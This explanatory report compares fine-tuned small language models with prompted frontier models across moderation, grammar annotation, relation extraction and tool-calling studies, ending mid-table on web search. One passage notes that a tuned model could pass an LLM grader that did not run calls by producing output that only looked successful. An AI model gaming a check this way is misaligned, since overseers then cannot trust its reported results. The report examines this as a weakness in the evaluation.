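This is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions with the prompt and the new model's predictions without it. Suppose the original model, with the shop's house rules in its prompt, gives the token "damage" a probability of 90 per cent, while the new model, without them, gives it 50 per cent. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training raises the new model's probability to 85 per cent, the divergence falls to about 0.01.

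In practice, Askell and colleagues followed these steps:

1. They put the prompt in front of many samples of text, half from ordinary training data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.
2. They ran a 52-billion-parameter model over each sample. At every position they stored the probabilities of the 50 likeliest next tokens, and grouped all the others into a 51st category.
3. They fine-tuned models of every size to match those probabilities without the prompt.

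The smaller models were therefore learning from a much larger prompted one. Distillation worked about as well as prompting on many, but not all, tests. Contractors who talked to both versions preferred the prompted one about 53 per cent of the time, which suggests a small loss from distillation. The same prompt made the smaller models worse at writing code but improved those with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

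Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, changed the procedure in two ways. The student now writes its own answer y to an input x, without the prompt c, and the prompted teacher gives its probabilities at each token of that answer. Training reduces the average over all tokens t of

D_KL(p_student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t)),

where y_<t is the answer so far. The student thus gets corrections on the kind of mistakes it actually makes. They also reversed the order of the two distributions, so the student pays most for favouring tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. Nobody has to label a correct answer.

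Ye and colleagues tested this on 500 medical multiple-choice questions with Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B. The model scored 59.4 per cent without a prompt and 66.4 with one. The older form of distillation raised the score to 71.0 and the new one to 76.3, after 50 training steps of 128 questions each. On a test of recognising harmful content, the two methods scored 83.3 and 83.1, compared with 69.5 for the prompt alone. Training the small model to follow the instructions on thousands of questions may have helped it more than including them in a prompt could.

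Restoring the original prompt after distillation can lower accuracy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that it did so in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. In their run of the medical test, Llama-3.2-3B scored 74.8 per cent without the prompt and 65.3 per cent with it, and 15.7 per cent of its correct answers became wrong. The training had adjusted only the model's behaviour without the prompt, so nothing made it behave the same way with the prompt. Penalising differences between the two cut the share of correct answers that became wrong to 1.6 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

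### When a policy changes overnight

Suppose the furniture shop publishes customer reviews and lets reviewers name its staff. One evening, after several customers harass a delivery driver, the manager decides that from midnight no review may include a name.

With a prompted large model, the manager edits one sentence in the prompt and the new rule applies to the next review. Nobody knows yet how accurately the model will apply it, but staff can check a few dozen decisions in the morning.

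A small model tuned on the shop's old decisions is harder to adapt to the new rule, because it was trained on thousands of reviews that contained names and were labelled acceptable. Moving the threshold won't help, since the scores still rank reviews by the old rule. The manager could add the new rule to the prompt, but the earlier training may override it.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice over duty to the group. At first the models could argue for either side on request. With more training, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the prompt asked for, and Llama-3.1's ability to follow requests for both sides fell almost to zero. Usually the model could no longer identify which answer matched the request. A little further training on that identification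 task restored both abilities to over 90 per cent.

These experiments used deliberately one-sided training on values, so they don't measure how a moderation model would respond to a new rule. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found similar results in a broader comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions, on tasks that require adapting to a description and examples in the prompt. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7.

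The shop would probably have to retrain. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) estimates that each policy change typically takes weeks of data collection, labelling and training when a moderation system for text, images and video has its policy in the weights. *From weeks to a day*, by Saberidokht at Airbnb, also reports that retraining takes weeks, which can leave bugs in place until the next release. Context distillation needs no new labels and might be quicker, but *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that every new context still needs its own training run. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) tries to avoid this with a system that produces the necessary weight changes much faster. Removing the old rule may be a separate problem, because the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes that it is hard to alter one thing in the weights without side effects.

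The shop could also have trained its small model to apply whatever policy it is given instead of memorising one. Chakrabarti and colleagues did this with CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model that outputs a single token, 0 or 1. They wrote policies on seven subjects, including hate speech and harassment, then produced stricter, looser and slightly altered versions of each. The same post therefore broke the rules in one training example and was acceptable in another, so the model could get the right answer only by using the policy in its prompt.

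On posts and policy versions held back from training, CoPE's F1 was 91 per cent for hate speech, 88 for self-harm and 73 for harassment, against 87, 88 and 30 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B, a similar-sized model without this training, scored 73, 70 and 50. CoPE and GPT-4o tied at 84 on a hate speech test from outside the project. These results call for some caution because GPT-4o dates from 2024, several of CoPE's developers work for the company behind CoPE, and the held-back policies were variations on the ones used in training. The method also needs rules clear enough for independent readers to agree on nearly every case, so it would suit a ban on names much better than a ban on rudeness.

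CoPE suggests that a fine-tuned model can change its rules quickly if training taught it to follow whichever rule it is given, rather than one fixed rule. Other designs keep the changeable part outside the model. *Case as Judge* (2026) stores past decisions in a library and changes the policy by updating the library, with no retraining.

### The case for prompting

OpenAI, which did much to popularise fine-tuning, is closing the service that lets customers fine-tune its models. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July it excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new training jobs from anyone.

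OpenAI explained its decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The email described models like GPT-5.5 as "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", and prompting as cheaper and faster. Some developers suspect other motives, and one in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* thought the company might be short of processors. Customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services, as well as any open-weight model. Even so, OpenAI could see how customers used its service, so its report that they need fine-tuning less is real evidence.

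Some test results suggest that prompted frontier models follow instructions reliably. They score close to 100 per cent on IFEval, a standard test of simple instructions such as word counts and required keywords. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.0 per cent on Tau2-bench Telecom, a simulation of customer service at a phone company, without any tuning of the prompt.

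*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, giving 14 models conversations of four to ten user turns with up to three constraints that a program could check. On average, the models met every constraint in 25.1 per cent of the tasks, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.4 per cent. Combining constraints caused much of the difficulty. With three constraints, most models succeeded only about a third as often as with one. Letting a model reason before it answered helped, raising Qwen3.5 27B's success rate from 22.3 to 37.6 per cent.

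The 14 models tested included neither GPT-5.5 nor any of the GPT-6 models, so these results don't refute OpenAI. They also don't show that a small tuned model would do better. Fine-tuning works best when the same few requirements apply every time, but these tasks used 54 kinds of constraint in changing combinations. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which had no special training for the test, scored only 14.8 per cent.

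Some customers who are losing access to fine-tuning say that prompting can't replace it. One, in the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, uses a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters and finds that a prompt with retrieved documents doesn't give them a consistent personality. This is a single user's experience, and Xu and colleagues found that models broke instructions given early in a conversation no more often than recent ones, but their conversations were short. They also cite SEQUOR, a test in which accuracy fell over the course of 50-turn conversations, and a fictional character may have to last much longer than that. The forum user will need an alternative anyway, because tuned models stop working when OpenAI shuts down the underlying model, and GPT-4.1 closes on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last date for training a new tuned model.

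## Accuracy on narrow tasks with labelled examples

Some tasks have known correct answers to check a model against. Once experienced staff have sorted a batch of complaints into categories, for example, anyone can count how often a model agrees with them, without relying on votes that the model's writing style could sway. Each complaint with its agreed category is a labelled example. Most of the examples are used to train the small model, and the rest are used to test both it and the larger model. Many of the published wins for tuned small models come from tasks like this, though some of the widest margins are due in large part to outdated rival models, minimal prompts or unusual labels.

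### Grammar annotation at Preply

The October 2026 study by Celikik and colleagues of grammar annotation at Preply is one of the most thorough recent comparisons. The model receives a sentence that a learner spoke in a lesson and a version corrected by another language model. It has to find every use of 34 grammar concepts, copy out the exact words of each use, decide whether the learner used the concept correctly, and explain any mistake. If a learner says "She don't like coffee", one annotation might mark "don't like" as an incorrect use of the present simple. The average sentence needs five or six annotations.

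The everyday test set has 689 utterances in the proportions found in ordinary lessons, and about half contain a mistake. The error-heavy test set has 2,977 utterances, nearly all with mistakes, because missing a real error is the product's most serious failure. Two people independently annotated every utterance in both sets, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers removed all these utterances from the training data.

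The models were scored on three increasingly strict criteria: the right concept, then also exactly the right words, then also the right verdict on whether the learner made a mistake. The table gives precision and then recall, in per cent.

| Test set and criterion | GPT-5.4, prompted | GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 0.8B model, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, concept only | 82.3 / 76.4 | 87.7 / 89.7 | 91.7 / 94.4 |
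| Everyday, strictest | 67.8 / 62.9 | 74.4 / 76.0 | 82.7 / 85.2 |
| Error-heavy, concept only | 84.9 / 74.3 | 89.7 / 86.6 | 93.5 / 91.6 |
| Error-heavy, strictest | 67.0 / 58.7 | 75.0 / 72.4 | 82.6 / 80.9 |

It helps to turn one row back into counts. The human annotators found 3,598 annotations in the everyday set. By the strictest criterion the small model got about 3,064 of them right, and its precision implies that it wrote about 3,703 in all:

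precision = 3,064 / 3,703 = 82.7%

recall = 3,064 / 3,598 = 85.2%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 83.9%

So about 639 of its annotations were wrong, and it missed 534 that it should have made. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4, with an F1 of 65.2 per cent, got about 1,074 wrong and missed 1,336. A near miss counts as two errors, because a model that marks only "don't" in the coffee sentence has written a wrong annotation and missed the right one. The strict scores therefore probably understate how good a learner would find the annotations.

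Serving the small model cost an estimated 6.2 per cent as much per lesson as serving GPT-5.4, hence the 16-fold saving. Celikik and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's cost in production, at a low reasoning setting, and projected the small model's from real traffic, load tests and public cloud prices. The estimate excludes the one-off cost of training and the cost of calls to GPT-5.4 when the small model fails. They give no cost for GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger comparison model.

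### What the labels contributed

The small model surprisingly did better than GPT-5.4, the model it learned from, but its training labels had first been reviewed and filtered. The researchers took 100,000 records from Preply's pilot, in which GPT-5.4 had annotated real lessons, and had GPT-5.4 review them one utterance at a time. The prompt for this review included a list of grammatical elements from a conventional parser and the word-by-word differences between the learner's sentence and the correction. A rule-based checker then removed annotations that broke the format, such as those that quoted words the learner never said.

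They also added 90,000 synthetic examples, mainly to cover mistakes and rare grammar such as the present perfect continuous, which appeared only 187 times in the raw training data. To make each example, they took the sequence of concepts from a real sentence, sometimes inserted an error into it, and asked GPT-5.4 to write a new sentence that followed the sequence.

To find out how much this mattered, they trained the same models on GPT-5.4's original annotations, with the same prompts, settings and number of training updates.

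| 0.8B model, recall by the strictest criterion | Raw labels | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday set | 44.5% | 85.2% |
| Error-heavy set | 40.9% | 80.9% |
| Error-heavy set, learners' mistakes only | 29.7% | 69.4% |
| Error-heavy set, nine rarest concepts | 21.1% | 66.9% |

With the raw labels, the small model's recall on the everyday set would have been 18 points lower than the prompted GPT-5.4's, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the win. The experiment compares the whole pipeline with none of it, so it doesn't show whether the review, the filtering or the synthetic examples helped most. Part of the problem with the raw-label models was that they misplaced the start or end of the quoted words. On the error-heavy set, requiring exactly the right words lowered their recall by about 24 points, compared with about 6 for the models trained on cleaned labels.

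Neither small model could do the task before tuning. The 4-billion-parameter model produced unreadable output on 27 to 33 per cent of examples, and the 0.8-billion one on far more. When the smaller model's output was readable, it contained far too many annotations, roughly 80,000 for 689 utterances, judging by its precision. After tuning, the smaller model failed on one example in 2,977. Tuning didn't always fix the problem, however. An earlier 0.6-billion-parameter model trained by the same recipe still produced unreadable output 57 per cent of the time, even though its training had appeared to go smoothly.

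The explanations written for learners have no answer key. GPT-5.5, the AI judge, appeared to rate GPT-5.4's explanations higher, but this difference disappeared once human reviewers had checked its verdicts. Anyone relying on the AI judge alone would have reported a loss of quality that the reviewers did not find.

All three researchers work for Preply, which uses the model in its product. The lesson data are private, so nobody outside the company can check the labels. Each result comes from a single training run, but the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is large enough that a second run would be unlikely to reverse it.

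### Relation extraction on public data

Christou and Tsoumakas, academics with no product to sell, used nine public test collections instead. Each example is a sentence with two marked names, and the model must choose the relation between them from a fixed list. One such relation is between a person and the place where they were educated. The researchers did all the training on one consumer graphics card, which took about 16 hours for each of the smaller models. The F1 scores below cover four of the seven general collections and the average for all seven.

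| Collection (number of relations) | Qwen2.5, 0.5B, tuned | RoBERTa, 0.125B, tuned | GPT-5.4, prompted | Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED (41) | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.531 | 0.445 |
| CoNLL04 (5) | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| GIDS (4) | 0.883 | 0.850 | 0.791 | 0.799 |
| REBEL (268) | 0.901 | 0.888 | 0.684 | 0.547 |
| Average of all seven | 0.828 | 0.826 | 0.693 | 0.662 |

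RoBERTa, a 2019 model, assigns a text to a category instead of generating an answer. This makes the task easier in one respect, because the model can't return anything outside its list of categories. But it scored within 0.002 of a generative model four times its size, so Christou and Tsoumakas attribute the lead over the frontier models to training on the task.

The 0.5-billion-parameter model had two worked examples in its prompt and the frontier models had none, which may have given it an advantage. A tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model, tested without worked examples as a check, averaged 0.821 and still beat both frontier models on all seven collections. The frontier models had other handicaps. GPT-5.4 ran at its default setting, with no reasoning before it answered, and a correct relation in the wrong wording counted as an error.

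Some of the collections are also poor tests of language ability. In CoNLL04, the types of the two names (a person and an organisation, say) determine the relation, so a five-line lookup table would score 1.000 without using the rest of the sentence. Beating GPT-5.4 on CoNLL04 is therefore weak evidence that a model understands text.

On literature, the margin depended heavily on where the labels came from. On Biographical, a human-labelled collection about people's lives, the best tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.917 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.832. About 23 per cent of the test examples also appeared word for word in the training data, but removing them left the gap almost unchanged. On PG-Fiction, which consists of passages from novels labelled by GPT-4o, the gap was five times as wide, at 0.749 to 0.324. GPT-4o's labels included 90 relations that weren't on the official list of 48. Scoring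 by the official list raises GPT-5.4 to 0.440 and hardly changes the tuned model's score. The Biographical result is more trustworthy, and its advantage of about eight points is still useful.

### Other recent comparisons

Recent studies from other companies and fields mostly agree on the direction, but they vary a lot in how strong the opposition was.

*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) concerns search assistants that must decide whether a question is clear enough to answer or needs clarification. A tuned 3-billion-parameter Granite model made the right decision 96.6 per cent of the time. The same model scored 64.8 per cent when it was only prompted, and GPT-4o, the best of the prompted models, scored 79.4 per cent. GPT-4o classed too many questions as clear, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol asked for clarification too often. A 20-billion-parameter model tuned for the task scored 90.1 per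 cent, lower than the tuned Granite model, but the two come from different families.

In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Mastercard, use small models to extract merchants' details from the garbled descriptions on card transactions. They compared 16 combinations of model and prompt before and after tuning, and tuning raised the F1 score of every one, by between 20.8 and 92.1 points. Their 8-billion-parameter production model scored 96.95 per cent, and a 4-billion-parameter replacement came within half a point. These figures measure how much tuning improves small models, not whether they beat a large one.

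In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) at Walmart combined a small fine-tuned model with a larger prompted one to sort open-ended survey answers into 16 topics. They trained a RoBERTa model on 21,000 labelled answers, with another 9,000 for validation, and it reached an F1 of 96 per cent. GPT-3.5 scored 79 per cent with a plain prompt and 83 per cent with the best prompt they found. They then used RoBERTa's answer whenever its confidence was at least 0.5 and sent the rest to GPT-3.5. The combination scored 97.5 per cent, at 4.4 per cent of the inference cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything.

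If we treat F1 roughly as the share of correct answers, RoBERTa alone would get 400 out of 10,000 wrong, and combining it with GPT-3.5 would reduce that to 250. If the cost is proportional to the number of answers, GPT-3.5 was used on only about 440 of the 10,000. GPT-3.5 was a much worse classifier overall but helped on the cases where RoBERTa's confidence was lowest, so a shop can sometimes use both.

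The paper appeared in October 2026, when GPT-3.5 was already several generations old, so the 13-point gap is weak evidence about current frontier models. The labelling costs are more informative, though the estimates date from 2023. Mathur and colleagues put the total cost of the RoBERTa model at about $11,000, nearly all of it for human annotation, while GPT-3.5 sorted 10,000 answers for $16. For $11,000, Walmart could have GPT-3.5 sort almost 7 million answers. An organisation that already has labels, as the furniture shop does, avoids the annotation cost.

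The largest margin comes from weaker evidence. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) trained OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, to call software tools such as weather or flight services. They used 187,542 training examples from ToolBench, a collection built around more than 16,000 real services. The tuned model passed 77.55 per cent of 1,100 test requests. ChatGPT, prompted to reason step by step, passed 26 per cent, and Claude passed 2.73 per cent.

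The tuned model was compared with models from 2023. It had learned the exact layout that the test expects, and ChatGPT decided which solutions passed by reading them, without running any of the calls, so a model could pass by writing something that looked like a successful solution. This worry is more serious because ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model also tuned on ToolBench, passed only 30 per cent. If training on the task were the whole explanation, ToolLLaMA should have done well too. Jhandi and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not work outside ToolBench. They work for Amazon Web Services, and they trained the model on SageMaker, a service that Amazon sells to companies training their own models.

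### Two studies from 2024

*Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) reported the same pattern two years earlier. It compared GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with fine-tuned models of 125 to 435 million parameters on four political science tasks. The table shows the percentage of texts each model classified correctly. The first column is the score from always giving the most common answer.

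| Task | Commonest answer | Best tuned small model | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of *New York Times* articles on the economy | 73 | 92 | 87 | 86 |
| Tweets for or against a Supreme Court nominee | 50 | 94 | 58 | 61 |
| Anger in German political texts | 71 | 89 | 20 | 15 |
| How strongly parties oppose the EU (three grades) | 83 | 92 | 38 | 26 |

Bucher and Martini conclude that zero-shot prompting copes badly with specialised tasks, but the anger result probably reflects a mismatch in the labels, the prompt or the scoring. GPT-4 scored 20 per cent on a yes-or-no question, whether a text expresses anger, where random guessing would score about 50. A model that couldn't recognise anger would not be wrong so reliably, so that row should not count as evidence about size or training. The newspaper task is a fairer comparison, and the tuned model led by five points there.

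In *LoRA Land*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned ten base models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, on each of 31 tasks. Of the resulting 310 models, 224 beat GPT-4 on their task. The best tuned model for each task scored 0.756 on average, compared with 0.661 for GPT-4. Picking the best of ten models after seeing the results slightly overstates the small models' advantage. Zephyr-7B, the best single base model, averaged 0.742 when tuned for each task.

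The lead over GPT-4 also varied widely between tasks, and four of them account for nearly 60 per cent of the total: the sentiment of tweets about Covid, topics of Reuters news articles, legal clauses, and questions about a passage. On the Reuters task GPT-4 scored 0.014, barely above the best untuned small model's 0.010, while the best tuned model scored 0.479. GPT-4 probably described the topics in words that didn't match the Reuters labels, since it can surely tell what a news article is about. Zhao and colleagues deliberately used the same simple style of prompt throughout, without adjusting it for any task or model. This makes the comparison easy to repeat but gives GPT-4 little information about the labels. They worked at Predibase, a company that sold software for tuning and running small models.

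GPT-4 outscored the tuned models on six tasks. It scored 0.829 on Python programming, against 0.433 for the best tuned model, and 0.774 against 0.589 on MMLU, a broad exam covering dozens of subjects. Zhao and colleagues describe both tasks as broader and more complex than those that suit tuned models. Tuning did not close the gap on either, even though each had more than 75,000 training examples available.

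### Learning the annotators' conventions

Results like the Reuters one raise the objection that it is unfair to compare a tuned model with a prompted one. The tuned model trains on thousands of labels from the same people, or the same model, that labelled the test set, so it can learn their conventions, including arbitrary ones. The large model has to guess anything the prompt leaves out, so its lower score may reflect missing information rather than an inability to do the task.

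The furniture shop classifies a complaint about a wardrobe that arrives late and scratched as damage, though another shop might reasonably classify it as late delivery. A model given only the names of the five categories can therefore interpret the complaint correctly and still choose a different category from the shop's.

Mathur and colleagues found many errors of this kind when they examined 100 survey answers that RoBERTa had sorted correctly and GPT-3.5 had not. One person had written only "Snack". GPT-3.5 put it under "No Complaint", but at Walmart it belonged under "Benefits" because it referred to providing snacks. GPT-3.5 also put a request for information about working hours under communication, while the answer key listed it under shifts. In 42 per cent of the errors, GPT-3.5 had picked a topic that was defensible but too general, and in another 35 per cent the text was very short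 or required knowledge of the company.

The most direct evidence comes from Preply, where Celikik and colleagues tested their tuned model on 200 sentences that GPT-5.5 had written and annotated, using different rules from Preply's for where a quotation should begin and end. The small model still found the right concepts, with an F1 of 93.5 per cent compared with 92.6 on the error-heavy set, and its quotations still overlapped with the expected ones. But its F1 for quoting exactly the right words fell from 87.6 to 62.9 per cent, because it was still following Preply's conventions, not because it had become worse at grammar. A prompted model makes similar errors when nobody explains the conventions to it.

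This suggests a way to estimate how much conventions contributed to Preply's main result. On the everyday set, the small model's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in recall was 9.1 points by the strictest criterion and 4.7 when only the concept had to be right. About half the lead therefore depended on the quoted words and the verdicts, mostly the quoted words. The remaining 4.7 points are harder to explain as a quirk of the annotators. GPT-5.6 Sol also had Preply's prompt, which included the rules for quotations as far as the company had managed to write them down.

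The usual reply is that following the conventions is the task. The shop wants complaints to reach the right team, so a brilliant newcomer who sends complaints about scratched wardrobes to the delivery team is making mistakes, however good their reasons. Preply's software highlights the quoted words on the learner's screen, so inconsistent quotations are a fault in the product. It makes no difference to the operator whether a model gets the answer from general intelligence or from having seen 300 similar cases.

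That reply is convincing for someone choosing a model for a known job. It doesn't support broader claims, such as that a 0.5-billion-parameter model understands relations between people better than GPT-5.4 does. It also depends on the labels recording what the operator wants. If the labels contain mistakes, a tuned model can learn them and score higher for repeating them. The 90 unofficial relations in PG-Fiction show how easily this could happen when another model wrote the labels.

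The disagreement then comes down to whether the conventions can be written out. If the shop's rule about wardrobes fits into a sentence, the manager can add it to the prompt, and the large model may then match the fine-tuned one. But staff may agree on hundreds of borderline complaints without being able to state the rule they follow, and then the examples are the only full record of it.

### Conditions for a win

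In the stronger comparisons, the model chooses its answer from a small, fixed set, such as 34 grammar concepts, 16 survey topics, a list of relations, or clear versus ambiguous. This limits what the small model has to learn and lets the researchers mark its answers automatically. The advantage disappears on more open-ended work, as in *LoRA Land*'s programming result and *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The latter study trained Microsoft's 3.3-billion-parameter Phi Silica on 93,000 short texts from presentation slides, each paired with a rewrite by GPT-5-Chat. Tuning raised Phi Silica's win rate against GPT-5-Chat from 22.3 to 29.7 per cent, but it still lost 64.3 per cent of comparisons.

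GPT-5-Chat also judged the rewrites, and given Preply's experience, its preference for its own needs checking. When it scored each rewrite separately, the gap was small, with 22.09 points out of 25 for the tuned model and 22.33 for GPT-5-Chat. Tadimeti and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, designed the judging rubric around an earlier study of human raters, but the reported win rates come from the AI judge. The tuned model may be closer to GPT-5-Chat than it appears from the win rate, but there is no sign in the study that it is ahead.

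To beat a larger model, a fine-tuned small model also needs enough labelled examples, though often fewer than people expect. Bucher and Martini found that their models improved quickly up to somewhere between 200 and 500 examples, then began to level off. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, found that small models needed an average of about 100 examples across eight tasks to match general large ones, but considerably more for tasks with only two possible answers. Those figures come from comparisons with large models from 2024 or earlier, and matching a stronger model takes more examples. Preply used about 187,000 examples, and its raw-label experiment suggests that a model trained on a large set of poor labels can perform much worse than the model that produced them.

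Finally, the test examples have to resemble the training examples. Researchers usually ensure this by setting aside part of a single collection for testing. This is a fair test for a job where next month's work looks like last month's, but it shows little about how a model would handle different work. Christou and Tsoumakas did not test their news-and-web specialists on fiction, or the fiction specialists on news, and they make no claim about how either would do. If the furniture shop starts selling garden sheds, its customers will complain about rot and missing roof panels, which none of the 5,000 sorted complaints mention. The 93 per cent accuracy the shop measured on its old complaints may no longer hold, and it will find out only by having staff sort a new batch by hand.

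## Multi-step tasks and training by reinforcement learning

The furniture shop's model makes one decision to sort a complaint but takes four steps to settle it, from looking up the order to writing to the customer. If the model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will settle about 81 per cent of complaints properly. At the same accuracy, a 20-step job would succeed 36 per cent of the time.

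Labelled examples are also less helpful for multi-step tasks. The shop could record its staff settling complaints and train a model to imitate them, but there are often several good ways to settle a complaint, and recordings of experienced staff rarely show how to recover from a mistake. It is easier to check at the end whether the right customer got the right refund. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses such checks. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. Unlike RLHF, it doesn't need a model of which answers people prefer.

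Small models trained this way have beaten some much larger prompted models at choosing tools and searching the web. But those larger models are more than a year old, and the small ones still lost on many of the harder tests.

### Learning from a group of attempts

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

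1. The model attempts the same task several times. It chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training software works out each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group.
4. The software adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

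Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, an NVIDIA project, give the formula for an attempt with reward R:

advantage = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 for each success and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each failure.

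| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | None |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | None | – |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect. When all eight attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

As with PPO, a limit on each update keeps training stable. Let ρ be the probability of an attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it, and let A be its advantage. Training tries to raise the average of

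min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, making a successful attempt more than 20 per cent more probable brings no further gain.

Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless search in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the search that found the answer. It takes many attempts to show that the pointless search is no more common in successes than in failures, which is one reason long tasks need a lot of training.

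### Choosing the right tools

An AI agent acts through software tools, and some collections contain more than 10,000 of them, too many for their descriptions to fit in a model's context window.

In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to choose tools from such collections. Each model first splits a request into substeps, such as finding a flight and finding a hotel. For each substep, a keyword search returns up to 15 candidate tools, and the model picks one.

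The models first learned from worked examples written by Llama 4 Maverick, a 402-billion-parameter Meta model. They then trained with GRPO, with separate rewards for planning and for picking tools. The picking reward was 1 for the correct tool and 0 otherwise. The planning reward was an F1 score based on whether the substeps led the search to the right tools. If a model writes three substeps for the flight and hotel request, and only two of them find a needed tool, precision is 2/3. If the flight tool ranks first in its search results and the hotel tool ranks second in its own, recall is (1 + 1/2) / 2, or 0.75, and the reward is about 0.71.

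Zhou and colleagues tested the models on 2,124 new requests from ToolBench, the collection on which Amazon's 350-million-parameter model had scored well. The scoring was stricter this time, because a model succeeded only if it chose exactly the right set of tools. The three small models succeeded on 37.6, 40.3 and 41.5 per cent of requests, in order of size. Maverick succeeded on 30.6 per cent with the best of four prompted workflows. Zhou and colleagues also tried the trained models on other collections without further training.

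| Success rate, % | Qwen3 8B, trained | Llama 4 Maverick, best prompted workflow |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3, used in training | 41.5 | 30.6 |
| ToolBench G2, mostly different tools | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Gorilla, one tool per request | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| CRAFT, one tool per request | 69.0 | 47.9 |
| TaskBench, several tools, new subjects | 72.8 | 80.6 |

The small model's skill at picking a tool carried over well. But on TaskBench, the only test that combined unfamiliar subjects with requests for several tools, Maverick scored about 8 points higher. Zhou and colleagues suggest that planning requires some knowledge of the subject.

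Maverick was also a weak baseline by the time of the study. Meta released it in April 2025, before GPT-5, and the study came out 18 months later without testing any current frontier model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't establish that a small trained model would beat one of those. Maverick also did poorly in the small models' workflow, scoring 10.1 per cent, while the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 20.5 per cent. Because the smaller model scored higher, the gap probably has more to do with how well the workflow suited each model than with ability.

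The task is also simpler than much multi-step work, because the models select tools but don't run them. The workflow assumes that no substep depends on the result of another, but the furniture shop can't decide on a refund until it has seen the order.

A smaller study did have models complete whole tasks. In *String*, Song, Kwak and Chang (2026) present software that shows an agent every application as a short text page with a few standard commands. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on records of their own agents using the software, then tested each model on 20 new tasks.

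| Model | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12 | 14 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 13 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 16 | 18 |

After tuning, the smaller Gemma model matched the untuned larger one, while the smaller Qwen model remained three tasks behind the larger one. Differences of two or three tasks in 20 could easily be due to chance, and Song and colleagues call the test an initial proof of concept. The reduction in the amount of text generated is more convincing because it was large in all four models, ranging from 52 to 79 per cent.

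### Searching the web

Search is a harder test of multi-step work because each query depends on what the previous ones found. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to search, read pages and answer questions. In one test, the model had to name an author from six clues, including the author's children, their parents' membership of the National Rifle Association, and a recurring nightmare about a wolf. After rejecting more than 20 candidates, it searched for the nightmare and found an interview with the novelist Melissa Marr. It then checked the other clues and finished after 140 steps.

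The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the six tests for which the paper also reports a GPT-5 score.

| Test | LiteResearcher-4B | GPT-5, high reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
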